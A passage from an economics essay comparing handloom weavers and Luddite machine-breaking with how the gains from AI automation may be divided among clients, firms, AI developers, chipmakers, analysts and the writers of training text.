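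The evidence that the power loom lowered weavers' earnings is much stronger after 1820. Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833, and their numbers grew fastest in 1824 and 1825. The looms also improved, though it is not clear by how much. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who thought that by the mid-1820s a boy with two looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a cottage weaver. Allen's speeds and hours suggest a figure closer to four. The family near Colne could still earn 23 shillings a week in 1820 but only 12 by 1833, nearly as large a proportional fall as the one between 1814 and 1820.

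Even then, low pay kept some hand looms going. In 1839 a Mr Symons, whom Cunningham quotes in *The Industrial Revolution*, observed that the power loom could have made many fabrics that were still woven by hand only because the weavers worked for so little. Wood's figures show the number of handloom weavers falling from 240,000 in 1831 to 135,000 in 1839, and to 3,000 in 1862. They do not support a claim from that time, also reported by Cunningham, that few hand looms in the cotton trade had stopped work altogether. The power loom came too late to have started the fall in pay, but it eventually destroyed the trade and is the best explanation of why pay never recovered.

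### Too many weavers, too few markets

The early fall in weavers' pay probably happened because people took up the trade faster than demand for hand-woven cloth grew. Between 1806 and 1820 the number of handloom weavers rose by 30 per cent while their pay fell by 59 per cent. If machines had been taking their work, the number of weavers should have levelled off or fallen.

Handloom weaving was quick to learn, could be done at home and took little money to start, and high pay during the boom made it attractive. Cunningham explains in *The Industrial Revolution* that once rates began to fall, weavers worked longer to keep up their incomes, which made the glut worse. He puts most of the blame for cutting prices on small masters with little capital.

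Members of Parliament gave much the same explanation at the time. On 19 May 1808 George Rose asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill setting minimum piece rates for cotton weavers. In the debate (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 May 1808 vol 11 cc425-8*), Davies Giddy argued that weavers were in distress because their wages had once been too high and had drawn more people into the trade than it could support. Sir Robert Peel, himself a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closing of foreign markets. Alexander Baring blamed the wartime Orders in Council, and none of the speakers mentioned machines.

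Bad trade explains the weavers' worst years better than it explains the long fall in their pay. War with the United States in 1812 threatened the supply of raw cotton, and Cunningham adds in *The Industrial Revolution* that peace did little for weavers, because German manufacturers bought English yarn and had it woven at home. But weavers' pay kept falling even as imports of raw cotton rose from 101 million pounds in 1815 to 152 million in 1820 and 264 million in 1830.

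The weavers wanted a legal minimum wage, but Parliament would not grant one. Rose claimed that the masters had agreed to his bill, though Peel doubted that many had. The Chancellor of the Exchequer predicted that employers who had to pay a fixed rate would keep only the best workmen. Rose withdrew the bill. When Lancashire weavers petitioned again the next February, Giddy compared a minimum wage to Robespierre's price controls in revolutionary France and moved to dismiss the petition, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 February 1809 vol 12 cc1051-3*. The House let the petition lie on the table, and nothing came of it. In 1813 about 10,000 weavers went on strike, which was then a crime, and the authorities jailed strikers. That same year, Parliament repealed the clauses of an Elizabethan statute that let magistrates set wages. Cunningham records that weavers in Lancashire came to rely on poor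 relief on top of their wages.

It is hard to know whether a minimum rate would have worked. Cunningham thinks many employers would have accepted one, since it would have stopped smaller rivals from undercutting them. Rose pointed out that magistrates already regulated piece rates in the silk trade, apparently with good results. But a minimum rate would not have reduced the number of people who wanted to weave. With entry still open, some would have earned the higher rate and others would have had no work, so the Chancellor's objection was reasonable. Parliament's refusal did not cause the fall in pay, although a minimum might have slowed it.

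### How skilled the weavers were

In their introduction and conclusion, Acemoglu and Johnson describe the weavers as skilled artisans whom machines displaced, but in the body of the article they say weaving was "easily learned" and generally did not need much skill. Bythell goes further and places the weavers among the "large and relatively unskilled trades". Allen, however, attributes their high pay to scarce skill.

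Part of the disagreement comes from treating weaving as a single job. Plain calico was easy to weave, and power looms made it first. Fine muslins and patterned cloths took more experience, and power looms could not make the full range of Lancashire cottons until about 1860. The Bolton manufacturer who remembered weavers in ruffled shirts came from a muslin district. Weavers also differed a good deal in speed, as the Chancellor's remark about keeping only the best workmen implies.

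Most weavers earned high wages in the 1790s more because they were scarce than because they were skilled. There was suddenly far more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so anyone who could work a loom was valuable. Within a few years tens of thousands of others had learned to weave, and the high wages could not last. The Yorkshire croppers were a better example of workers whose skill took years to acquire.

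This makes the weavers more like workers in an occupation that has grown quickly during a boom than like surgeons or barristers, who train for years and whose professions limit who may practise. In a boom occupation, pay is high because employers can't hire fast enough, but newcomers can learn the work in months. Pay could therefore fall a long way even without AI.

The comparison is more worrying for professions that AI could make easier to enter. If AI allowed people with a few months' training to do work that used to take years to learn, a profession could become overcrowded, as weaving did, even if AI never did the whole job by itself. The weavers' history shows how badly pay can fall in an overcrowded trade, but it doesn't show whether AI will lower the barriers to entry, because weaving was easy to enter from the start.

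### Who gained from cheap cotton

The cotton industry grew while its weavers got poorer. It produced about 1 per cent of Britain's national income in the early 1780s and 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13. Exports of cotton goods rose from £0.8 million a year in 1784–86 to £18.7 million a year in 1814–16, and their share of all exports rose from 6 to 42 per cent.

Workers as a group received less of this money. If everyone earned the average for their group, the industry paid about £229,000 a week in wages in 1806 and £164,000 in 1820. The wage bill fell by 28 per cent while the number of workers rose by a third. The main gain for workers was about 36,000 more factory jobs, at roughly the same pay as before.

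Some mill owners became very rich. Acemoglu and Johnson write of "huge profits" for successful entrepreneurs but acknowledge that no complete series of profits exists to show how typical these were. Allen cites an estimate that capital in cotton textiles earned about 13 per cent, within the 10 to 15 per cent that investors expected. Owners can get rich at an ordinary rate of return if they keep investing more capital, and competition seems to have stopped most of them from earning much above that rate. Among the inventors, Arkwright made a fortune, while Samuel Crompton, who invented the spinning mule, died poor. Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on power looms that never made a profit, and Parliament later gave him £10,000 in compensation.

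Competition passed much of the saving on to cloth buyers. The premium that weavers lost was large for each of them but only a small part of this saving, because yarn made up about two-thirds of the price of the cloth Allen studied. He calculates that if weavers had earned a labourer's wage in 1800–14, a piece would have cost 249 pence instead of 279, or 11 per cent less. Clothing took about 8 per cent of a working family's budget, so even if all its clothes had become cheaper by that much, the family would have saved less than 1 per cent of its spending.

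Many of those customers were not British, since so much of the cloth went abroad. German manufacturers benefited too, because they could buy cheap English yarn. So did American planters, whose cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe this growth without mentioning that enslaved people grew the cotton.

### When wages elsewhere began to rise

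Other workers may still have gained from machinery, but whether they had by 1830 depends to a surprising extent on the price of bread.

The economic historians Charles Feinstein, Robert Allen and Gregory Clark have each estimated real wages, meaning what wages would buy, for the whole British economy. Their figures for money wages are very similar, and all three find that real wages hardly grew before 1815. Their estimates for 1815 to 1851 differ because they use different price indices. Over those years, real wages rose by 21 per cent in Feinstein's estimate, 25 per cent in Allen's and 51 per cent in Clark's.

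Bread was the largest item in a working family's budget. Clark suspected that bakers had been selling worse bread, so he estimated its price from the price of wheat instead of using recorded bread prices. Allen used recorded prices for a standard loaf whose quality was fixed by law. He attributed the gap between wheat and bread prices to better milling, more competition among millers, and a reform in 1757 that ended the high mark-ups magistrates had allowed bakers. The two also disagreed at first about what share of their budget families spent on bread. Clark's original figure of 18.5 per cent relied partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, and he later raised it to around 30 per cent, close to Allen's. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen on the prices, which seems right because Clark has no direct evidence that the bread got worse.

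Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda took a different approach in 2023, starting from farm wages and adjusting for the movement of people between counties. Their measure of real wages rises by 13 per cent between 1770 and 1833 with Clark's prices, and by 8 per cent with Allen's. Both figures are lower than Clark's 40 per cent for the same period, and lower even than the 21 per cent found by Feinstein, a pessimist. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda are still usually counted with Clark as optimists, because they prefer his prices.

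Clark's estimates show real wages beginning to rise in the 1810s. Feinstein's and Allen's show little growth until the middle or late 1820s, and no clear break from the old trend until well into the 1830s. Nearly everyone agrees that wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s, although cotton factory workers saw little improvement until about 1850. These dates don't show what machines did to wages in general, because workers in this period also had to cope with war, bad harvests and unprecedented population growth, as Mokyr stresses. The handloom weavers' real pay fell steeply between 1806 and 1820, whether adjusted with Clark's prices or Allen's.

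National averages also hide large differences between trades. A coal hewer in Northumberland earned about 2¾ shillings a day in 1800 and almost exactly the same in 1822. In Lancashire, Allen finds that weavers, farm labourers and building labourers earned similar amounts around 1770. Farm labourers' real pay then changed little, while building labourers' pay rose steadily. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver. On Feinstein's and Allen's dating, someone who took up the loom at twenty in 1806 would have been nearly fifty before national wages were clearly rising.

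## Who gains when AI does skilled work

Competition forced cotton manufacturers to pass much of what they saved on to people who bought cloth, through lower prices. The savings from AI may reach customers in the same way, but only if nobody between the chip factory and the final customer can keep them.

### A report that used to cost $1,000

In an invented example, a consulting firm sells market reports. An analyst spends 20 hours on each one at $50 an hour, and the client pays $1,000. For simplicity, the firm has no other costs and makes no profit. The firm then starts using an AI model that drafts each report for $20. The analyst still needs four hours to check and rewrite the draft, which costs $200, so each report now costs $220 to produce, $780 less than before.

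If rival firms can use the same model and clients compare prices, the firms will undercut one another until the report sells for $220, and the client saves $780. If clients don't compare prices, perhaps because they trust this firm or don't know how it now works, the firm can keep charging $1,000 and pocket the difference. If no other model will do, the AI developer can charge up to $800 for the draft, because the firm collects $1,000 and pays its analyst $200. If clients insist on that particular analyst's judgement, the analyst can take the $780 as higher pay.

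| | Client pays | Developer receives | Analyst receives | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | – | $1,000 | $0 |
| Firms compete on price | $220 | $20 | $200 | $0 |
| Clients go on paying the old price | $1,000 | $20 | $200 | $780 |
| Only one developer's model will do | $1,000 | $800 | $200 | $0 |
| Clients insist on this analyst | $1,000 | $20 | $980 | $0 |
| A mixture | $600 | $60 | $240 | $300 |

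Most real cases are probably mixtures. In the mixture shown here, the client saves $400, the firm gains $300, and the developer and the analyst each get $40 more than the bare minimum. The analyst's hourly rate rises from $50 to $60, but each report takes 16 fewer hours, so analysts as a group earn less unless clients order many more reports. At a price of $220, clients would have to order five times as many to keep the analysts as busy as before, which requires an elasticity of demand of about 1.06.

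Most of the $780 used to go to the analyst, so it is also not a net gain to society. If competition among firms lowers the price and the analyst fills the 16 free hours with other work at $30 an hour, the client gains $780 and the analyst loses $320, for a net gain of $460. An analyst who finds no other work loses $800, which is $20 more than the client saves.

### What AI costs its users

AI companies' customers have gained a great deal from falling prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3.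 Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price falls fastest just after a capability first appears, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If they are right, a developer able to charge $800 for the draft could not do so for long.

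Nils Lehr, a reader, objected in a comment under the article that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may come from this subsidy. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark questions are also a poor stand-in for finished work. Someone still has to check the answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own offices. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

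Cheaper AI does little for the client in the example. A 13-fold fall would cut the developer's fee from $20 to about $1.50, a saving of less than 2 per cent of the report's original price. Nearly all of the client's gain depends on whether the consulting firm passes on what it saves on the analyst. Epoch's figures cover what AI companies charge, not what consultants, translators or lawyers then charge their clients.

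### Developers and their suppliers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to publish its accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But it spent $17.5 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

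The company mainly blamed computing capacity obtained under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and staff pay in shares, its profit was 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent. Shareholders still bear the cost of pay in shares, so the adjusted figure makes the company look slightly more profitable than it is. Such pay also shows that AI has made one group of skilled workers, the developers' own staff, much better off.

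These accounts partly answer Lehr. A loss of 3 cents on each dollar of revenue can't explain much of a 13-fold fall in price, at least at Anthropic. The accounts also show the effect of competition, since contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

Much of what customers pay Anthropic goes to its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If the consulting firm's $20 went to Anthropic and was spent in the same proportion, a little under $12 would go on computing.

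The suppliers' margins are far higher. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to late October 2026 and operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67 cents for every dollar of sales. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8 per cent. Other suppliers of scarce parts have gained too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a working paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that prices had climbed for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips.

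Companies that make the parts AI developers can't get enough of seem to be in the strongest position at the moment. This may not last, because high margins give rivals and customers a reason to design their own chips. It is also unclear how much of NVIDIA's profit comes from savings that AI has already produced. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors and lenders are paying for data centres now in the hope of savings later. If those savings fall short, some of the chipmakers' profit will have come from investors' and lenders' losses.

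### Shareholders, workers and the economy

People who owned shares in a few companies have gained most visibly. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half.

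Workers' share of output (the labour share) in American businesses outside farming was 52.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). It probably fell again in the third quarter, when output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent and unit labour costs, what employers pay for the labour in each unit of output, fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The labour share equals unit labour costs divided by the price of output, so it must have fallen unless businesses cut their prices by at least as much.

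The same two figures imply that hourly pay, including benefits, rose at a rate of about 2.9 per cent. Furman notes that inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, so real pay probably rose by less than 1 per cent. Quarterly figures are erratic, though, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a lower figure for productivity growth over the whole year, 2.1 per cent.

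AI probably did not cause most of this. Carollo and colleagues found that its effects on jobs and on national productivity were still small. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity to things that began before generative AI spread, and point out that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, and the models have improved since.

AI can, however, lower the labour share without lowering anybody's pay. NVIDIA's operating income is running at about $310 billion a year, equal to roughly 0.9 per cent of American GDP. Not all of that counts as American output, but profits this large at a company with relatively few employees reduce workers' share of total income even if every wage stays the same. An analyst whose pay has not changed has no particular reason to worry about that. The labour share is therefore a better guide to who receives new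 income than to who loses existing income.

The economist Paul Krugman is gloomier, calling AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replies that construction workers have already gained. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, most of all in the trades that build data centres, and construction workers' real wages have risen since mid-2022. But measuring from mid-2022 makes the wage gain look larger, because inflation was then near its peak. Krugman would presumably reply that construction makes up only about a third of a data centre's cost. Furman also finds that, over the past year, spending on non-residential buildings other than data centres and power fell by 13 per cent after allowing for construction costs. Smith is right that ordinary workers have received some of the money, but some of those building data centres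 would otherwise have been building factories and offices.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the AI boom's effect on the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, so GDP was only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Including the stock market boom, which encourages shareholders to spend, the gain was about 0.6 per cent, and unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower.

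These are gains from spending, like those from any large building programme. The simulation leaves out the kind of gain in the consulting example, where the same report takes fewer hours. Furman sees some signs of that too but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he told the Chinese financial outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Productivity grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year over that period, or roughly 14 per cent in total.

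Furman's explanation for the small figure was that perhaps only a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well and were getting large gains. Most had not seriously started, and others were paying staff to experiment without yet producing more. If he is right, few firms have yet had $780 to divide. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he saw no AI miracle in the productivity figures.

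### The people who wrote the training text

Nobody in the table pays the people whose writing was used to train the model to draft reports, and some of those people think they are owed something. This claim has no close parallel in 1812. Developers trained AI models on the work of writers, translators and programmers who now compete with those models, but the shearing frame that took the croppers' work was not made using cloth they had finished.

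*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI companies' use of shared knowledge to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had the right to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood on land that belonged to a local lord. Enclosure turned the land into ordinary private property, mostly owned by wealthy landowners, and many villagers lost their livelihoods. Scientists, Wikipedia editors and open-source programmers similarly maintain a shared stock of knowledge, which AI companies have turned into something they can sell.

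Williams concedes that the comparison is inexact. When a sheep eats grass, other sheep can't eat it, but a model can learn from an article without taking it away from anyone. Williams thinks the damage is to the people who keep the commons in order. Volunteers and editors now have to sort through masses of machine-written submissions, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with AI. Williams also cites an estimate of more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. People may stop maintaining the commons if the work becomes miserable enough.

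To show how much the writers contributed, Williams relies on a 2025 paper by Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who estimated the cost of paying people to write a model's training text. They found that the text would be the most expensive part of building a major model if developers had to pay for it. Their assumptions were cautious and would underestimate the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400.

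This is good evidence that developers got something very valuable for almost nothing, but it doesn't establish what they ought to pay. The cost of replacing all the text at once is a poor guide to the value of any one piece, because a model would be hardly any worse without a particular article. People also wrote most of this material for reasons other than training models, and employers or readers had already paid some of them for it.

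The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of books. Williams calls such sums a pittance beside the trillions that AI companies hope to earn. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $1.5 billion every eight days. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) explains that the settlement covered claims over pirated copies of books. It was not a fee for training, so it gives other writers little help if a developer obtained their work lawfully.

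Developers' main legal defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. The Rio Times reports that two California judges accepted this defence for AI companies in June 2025, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected it for a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. Williams replies that something may be legal and still unjust. That is true, but it does not settle what a just payment would be.

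A second reply is that AI companies give a good deal back. People who wrote for Wikipedia can use the models too, often at very low prices, and AI has produced important new mathematics that anyone can read. Williams accepts this but objects that most researchers do not work for profit, while the companies selling AI hope to make fortunes. The objection is strongest against companies that do make fortunes. If competition keeps the price of a draft near its cost, most of the value of the training text goes to the people who use the models, and what looks like enclosure in Williams's account is closer to a subsidy from writers to users. At the moment chipmakers are making the fortunes, and it is hard to see what claim writers have on them.

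A royalty would also be smaller than many writers might hope. A 10 per cent royalty on AI revenue would take $2 of the $20 fee in the example and none of the $780. Applied to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, it would raise $6.8 billion a year, or $68 each if 100 million people had a claim. Payment makes more sense for people who can withhold something developers still need, such as new specialist writing, or for the institutions that maintain the commons. A few hundred million dollars a year would help the editors and software maintainers who are clearing up machine-written submissions much more than it would help 100 million people sharing it.

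### Whether competition is enough

Economists have usually expected competition to bring the gains from automation to workers eventually, through lower prices and new spending. According to the MIT brief on their work, Acemoglu and Johnson think workers also need new tasks or growing demand in related trades, and enough power to claim a share.

Competition passes gains on, as the price of AI shows, but in the consulting example they go to the client, and the analyst benefits only as a customer for other people's cheaper work. If the client is a business with competitors, it may have to lower its own prices, which would spread the $780 thinly over thousands of people. Such savings could still add up to a great deal. Cheap cotton affected only a small part of a working family's budget, whereas AI may reduce the cost of legal advice, software, teaching and much of medicine, though it will do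 less to lower rents. An analyst who loses a third of their income needs the things they buy to become a third cheaper to break even, and there is no sign of such a fall in the current figures.

Acemoglu and Johnson therefore have the better argument about the workers whose tasks AI takes over, even if the handloom weavers are a weaker example than they suggest. The analyst's income would recover if another employer wanted those 16 hours. The economists who trust competition assume that such an employer will appear, and they may be right, but cheaper reports do not guarantee it.

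### Proposals for sharing the gains

Acemoglu, Johnson and their MIT colleague David Autor would rather change how AI is used than redistribute the gains afterwards. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, they argue that AI could help people without long training take on work now done by doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Autor cites a study in which clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound obtained high-quality images using an AI tool. Johnson compares the idea to the rise of nurse practitioners, who do some work that only doctors used to do.

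This would be good for patients and for the clinicians, and it would probably raise pay in the middle of the scale. It is less obviously good for the doctors, who are like a trained knitter watching a hosier give a frame to an unapprenticed worker. It is also hard to arrange, because one hospital can use a model to help its technicians do more while another uses the same model to employ fewer of them. Governments have some influence through research grants, their own purchases and the rules on who may do which work, but they don't choose how most employers use AI.

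Stronger bargaining power would help the analyst if the firm keeps some of the saving from AI. If clients go on paying $1,000 and the analyst secures half of the saving, she earns $590 for four hours' work instead of $200. But if competition has pushed the price down to $220, a firm that pays its analyst more than $200 loses money on every report. To raise pay then, a union would have to cover every firm in the trade, much as the cotton weavers' minimum rate was meant to bind every master. Clients could still send the work abroad or use the model themselves.

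Taxing the gains is similarly difficult. The American federal tax of 21 per cent on profits would collect $164 from the consulting firm if it kept the whole $780, and nothing if the client got the money. A tax on AI developers alone would miss most of the money in either case, and Anthropic has little profit to tax at present. NVIDIA makes large profits, but a special tax on chip profits would raise much less if those margins shrank.

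Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that AI able to do any cognitive task could leave people with few economic roles. He told Knowable Magazine that societies might then need a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work. Unlike the other proposals, it would reach people who have no employer to bargain with and have written nothing that an AI developer wants. Its weakness is that it would be expensive. Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, which is nearly 10 per cent of GDP and more than ten times NVIDIA's operating income at its latest rate.

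The country could afford a basic income more easily if AI made it much richer. Furman told Yicai his best guess was that AI would raise productivity growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. After ten years, output would be about 10 per cent higher than otherwise, and a basic income of $1,000 a month would use up almost all of that gain. Korinek has a much more powerful technology in mind, and if growth were several times faster, the country could easily pay for a basic income. On Furman's forecast, a government would have to choose between a much smaller payment to everyone and a larger one to the people who had lost their work.

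## Machine-breaking as a way of bargaining

The framework knitters and croppers could not hope for a share of the savings from machines through a basic income or a profits tax. They had to make employers pay them more or stop using the machines. Most of them could not vote, and unions were illegal. In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm (1952) argued that such workers often broke machines for much the same reason that later workers went on strike. He called this "collective bargaining by riot".

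Hobsbawm distinguished machine-breaking as a way of bargaining from attacks by workers who wanted to get rid of a new machine. When workers were bargaining, the machine hardly mattered, and they damaged whatever property would hurt the employer most to lose, which might be raw wool, finished cloth or a hayrick. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise, though they did not object to the machinery.

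### Why workers attacked property

Ordinary strikes were hard to organise in the hosiery trade because knitters worked alone or in small groups across many villages and had no strike fund. A hosier could usually replace strikers with others who needed the money, but if the strikers broke a frame, their replacements couldn't use it either.

The knitters' tactics also depended on who owned the frames. In an 1814 letter that Hobsbawm quotes, the town clerk of Nottingham wrote about a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the firm's knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt it simply by stopping work. Most other hosiers rented frames to their knitters "and through them acquire entire control of their workmen". The clerk thought that destroying frames was perhaps the knitters' most effective weapon against those firms. A hosier could take a rented frame away from a troublesome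 knitter, but until he did, his property stood unguarded in a cottage.

In the bargaining formula, a threat lowers v, the profit an employer could make without the worker. In the earlier example, the worker got 50 when v was 40. If refusing the worker's terms adds an expected loss of 20 from damage, v falls to 20 and the wage rises to 60. The expected loss is the cost of the damage multiplied by the chance that it happens, so a hosier might pay more even if none of his frames are broken.

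Employers saw machine-breaking as a risk of cutting wages. In 1829 a House of Lords committee asked a leading colliery manager whether mine owners on the Tyne and Wear could cut wages without risking the destruction of their mines and machinery, and he said he thought they could not.

A threat to break machines could even save a job that a machine had made unprofitable. If the machine brings in 70, no wage is acceptable to both the employer and the cropper. If the threat adds an expected loss of 20 to using the machine, the employer does better to keep the cropper at a wage of 45.

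Machine-breaking could work as bargaining only if employers who gave way were safe from attack. Griffin calls the jack-wires that knitters left in churches at Arnold "hostages", since a hosier who met the knitters' terms could get them back and soon have working frames again. At Bulwell, the attackers spared the standard frames, which showed other hosiers which work would put their frames at risk. When some silk hosiers agreed to pay sixpence a pair more for black stockings, the workmen published a letter of thanks naming every firm that had signed. Randall takes this to mean that those firms' frames were now exempt from attack.

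The Luddites did not always keep their side of the bargain. James Brook of Honley, near Huddersfield, had already dismantled his new shearing frame when they came. They smashed it anyway, but left his hand shears alone.

Hobsbawm also saw that riots could stop a sudden wage cut or influence the terms of a yearly contract, but were a poor way to keep people out of a trade, which takes constant pressure. This was a problem for knitters who wanted hosiers to stop hiring colts.

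### Strikes and fires in Wiltshire

Hobsbawm remarked that organised unions hardly existed yet in the trades he described. Randall and Griffin think the machine-breakers were better organised than this suggests, and some of their best evidence comes from the Wiltshire Outrages of 1802.

Wiltshire's shearmen, who did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers, belonged to a union called the Brief Institution. In Trowbridge, according to the website Tolpuddle Martyrs, they had a closed shop, meaning employers could hire only union members. Their membership cards bore the words "Industry, Freedom and Friendship". Trowbridge Museum's *Research Spotlight Thomas Helliker* says they were allied with the Yorkshire croppers.

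In April 1802 two clothiers at Warminster introduced gig mills, and the shearmen went on strike. As the strike spread, somebody cut down one clothier's trees and others set fire to ricks and barns. Even farm workers refused to help put out the flames. At Staverton, John Jones asked for soldiers and provocatively installed shearing frames in his new six-floor factory. A crowd attacked it, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows.

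On the night of 22 July, armed men burned down Thomas Naish's mill at Littleton. KA Canal Times' *Thomas Helliker* puts the loss at about £8,000. The authorities arrested Thomas Helliker, a nineteen-year-old apprentice who worked for Naish and whom later writers call the Trowbridge martyr.

These men had a union and had gone on strike before they rioted, so they knew other ways to bargain. Randall makes a similar case for 1812. The Yorkshire croppers had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and the cotton weavers had organised a regional strike in 1808 and won a 20 per cent rise, though it soon disappeared. The objection is weaker for the villages around Nottingham, where Griffin accepts Roberts's finding that neither unions nor appeals to the law played a central part.

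It also weakens Hobsbawm's argument less than Griffin suggests. Hobsbawm said that the lack of unions made little difference to his case, and he himself described the shearmen as highly organised. But his critics are right that workers often used riots alongside strikes and petitions, not only in place of them.

### What the attacks won

Wiltshire was one of the clearer successes. Some employers raised wages for a time, and many of the offending mills stopped work. Griffin finds that for several years afterwards only the keenest innovators there used gig mills and shearing frames. Hobsbawm quotes an 1816 petition whose signatories recalled that there had been "no giggs nor Frames" in Trowbridge during the war and complained that their use was now growing every day.

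Workers who kept machines out of their own district could still lose their jobs to the same machines elsewhere, however. Hobsbawm mentions a belief that fear of the Norwich weavers had stopped employers from bringing machines into that city. By 1816, Griffin reports, competition from mechanised Yorkshire had left the cloth industry of Essex and East Anglia, the region around Norwich, with almost no work.

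In Nottinghamshire the gains lasted a few months at most. The old prices that hosiers recommended in March 1811 held through the summer. In November the hosiers moved their prices closer to what the workmen wanted, and on 4 December they offered to consider further proposals if the disorder ended. The attacks fell off, but nobody could make every hosier pay the agreed prices, and those who paid less could undersell the rest. Once it became clear that many hosiers would ignore the agreement, the attacks resumed. By the end of January knitters had broken nearly a hundred frames in a single week.

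In the North, the small master dressers who gave up their shearing frames did not try to reinstall them that year, but the large mills kept theirs running behind armed guards. After crowds had twice attacked its power-loom mill, the Middleton firm Burton's announced that it would stop using the looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses. Randall finds no wider concession on power looms. Binfield mentions other concessions on wages and machinery, but employers could later take most of them back.

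### How the government changed the odds

Workers could once expect some help from the state. When West Country weavers rioted in 1726–27, the government complained that local clothiers had needlessly antagonised the weavers by arresting rioters. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. In 1812, however, ministers treated frame-breaking almost as insurrection. When the House of Lords rejected the knitters' bill, Lord Sidmouth said he hoped nobody would propose such a principle there again.

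More votes would have helped the knitters, but perhaps not enough. In 1778 Nottingham's stockingmakers used their influence to elect an MP who supported them, but their bill still failed. They responded by destroying about 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, who had given evidence against them.

Punishment weakens the worker's position in the bargaining formula. A worker who carries out a threat risks prison, transportation or hanging. If that risk is as bad as losing 20, the worker's position without a deal falls from 40 to 20, and the wage drops from 60 back to 50, where it was before anyone made a threat. Guards and patrols also help the employer by reducing the damage he can expect.

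Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, but the harsher penalty could deter people only if witnesses would give evidence. George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, warned that his informers would refuse to help if their information could get a man hanged. The Act did not apply to the five men convicted at the Nottinghamshire assizes that March, because they had committed their offences before it passed, and the court sentenced them to seven or fourteen years' transportation. Randall calls the Act ineffectual as a tool of prosecution but thinks that, with extra troops, it transformed the atmosphere in the Midlands.

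Hobsbawm gives a figure of 12,000 troops, while Randall cites 35,000, including roughly 24,000 local militia. General Maitland marched about 7,000 of his men through Manchester over three days as a show of strength.

Spies had more trouble with the croppers than with other groups. A man had to show that he could finish cloth before he could get into a croppers' meeting, and Maitland tried and failed to recruit West Country shearmen to spy on them. This protection weakened as people from other trades joined. In July 1812 a hatter gave the Luddite oath to a spy named McDonald at an inn in Halifax.

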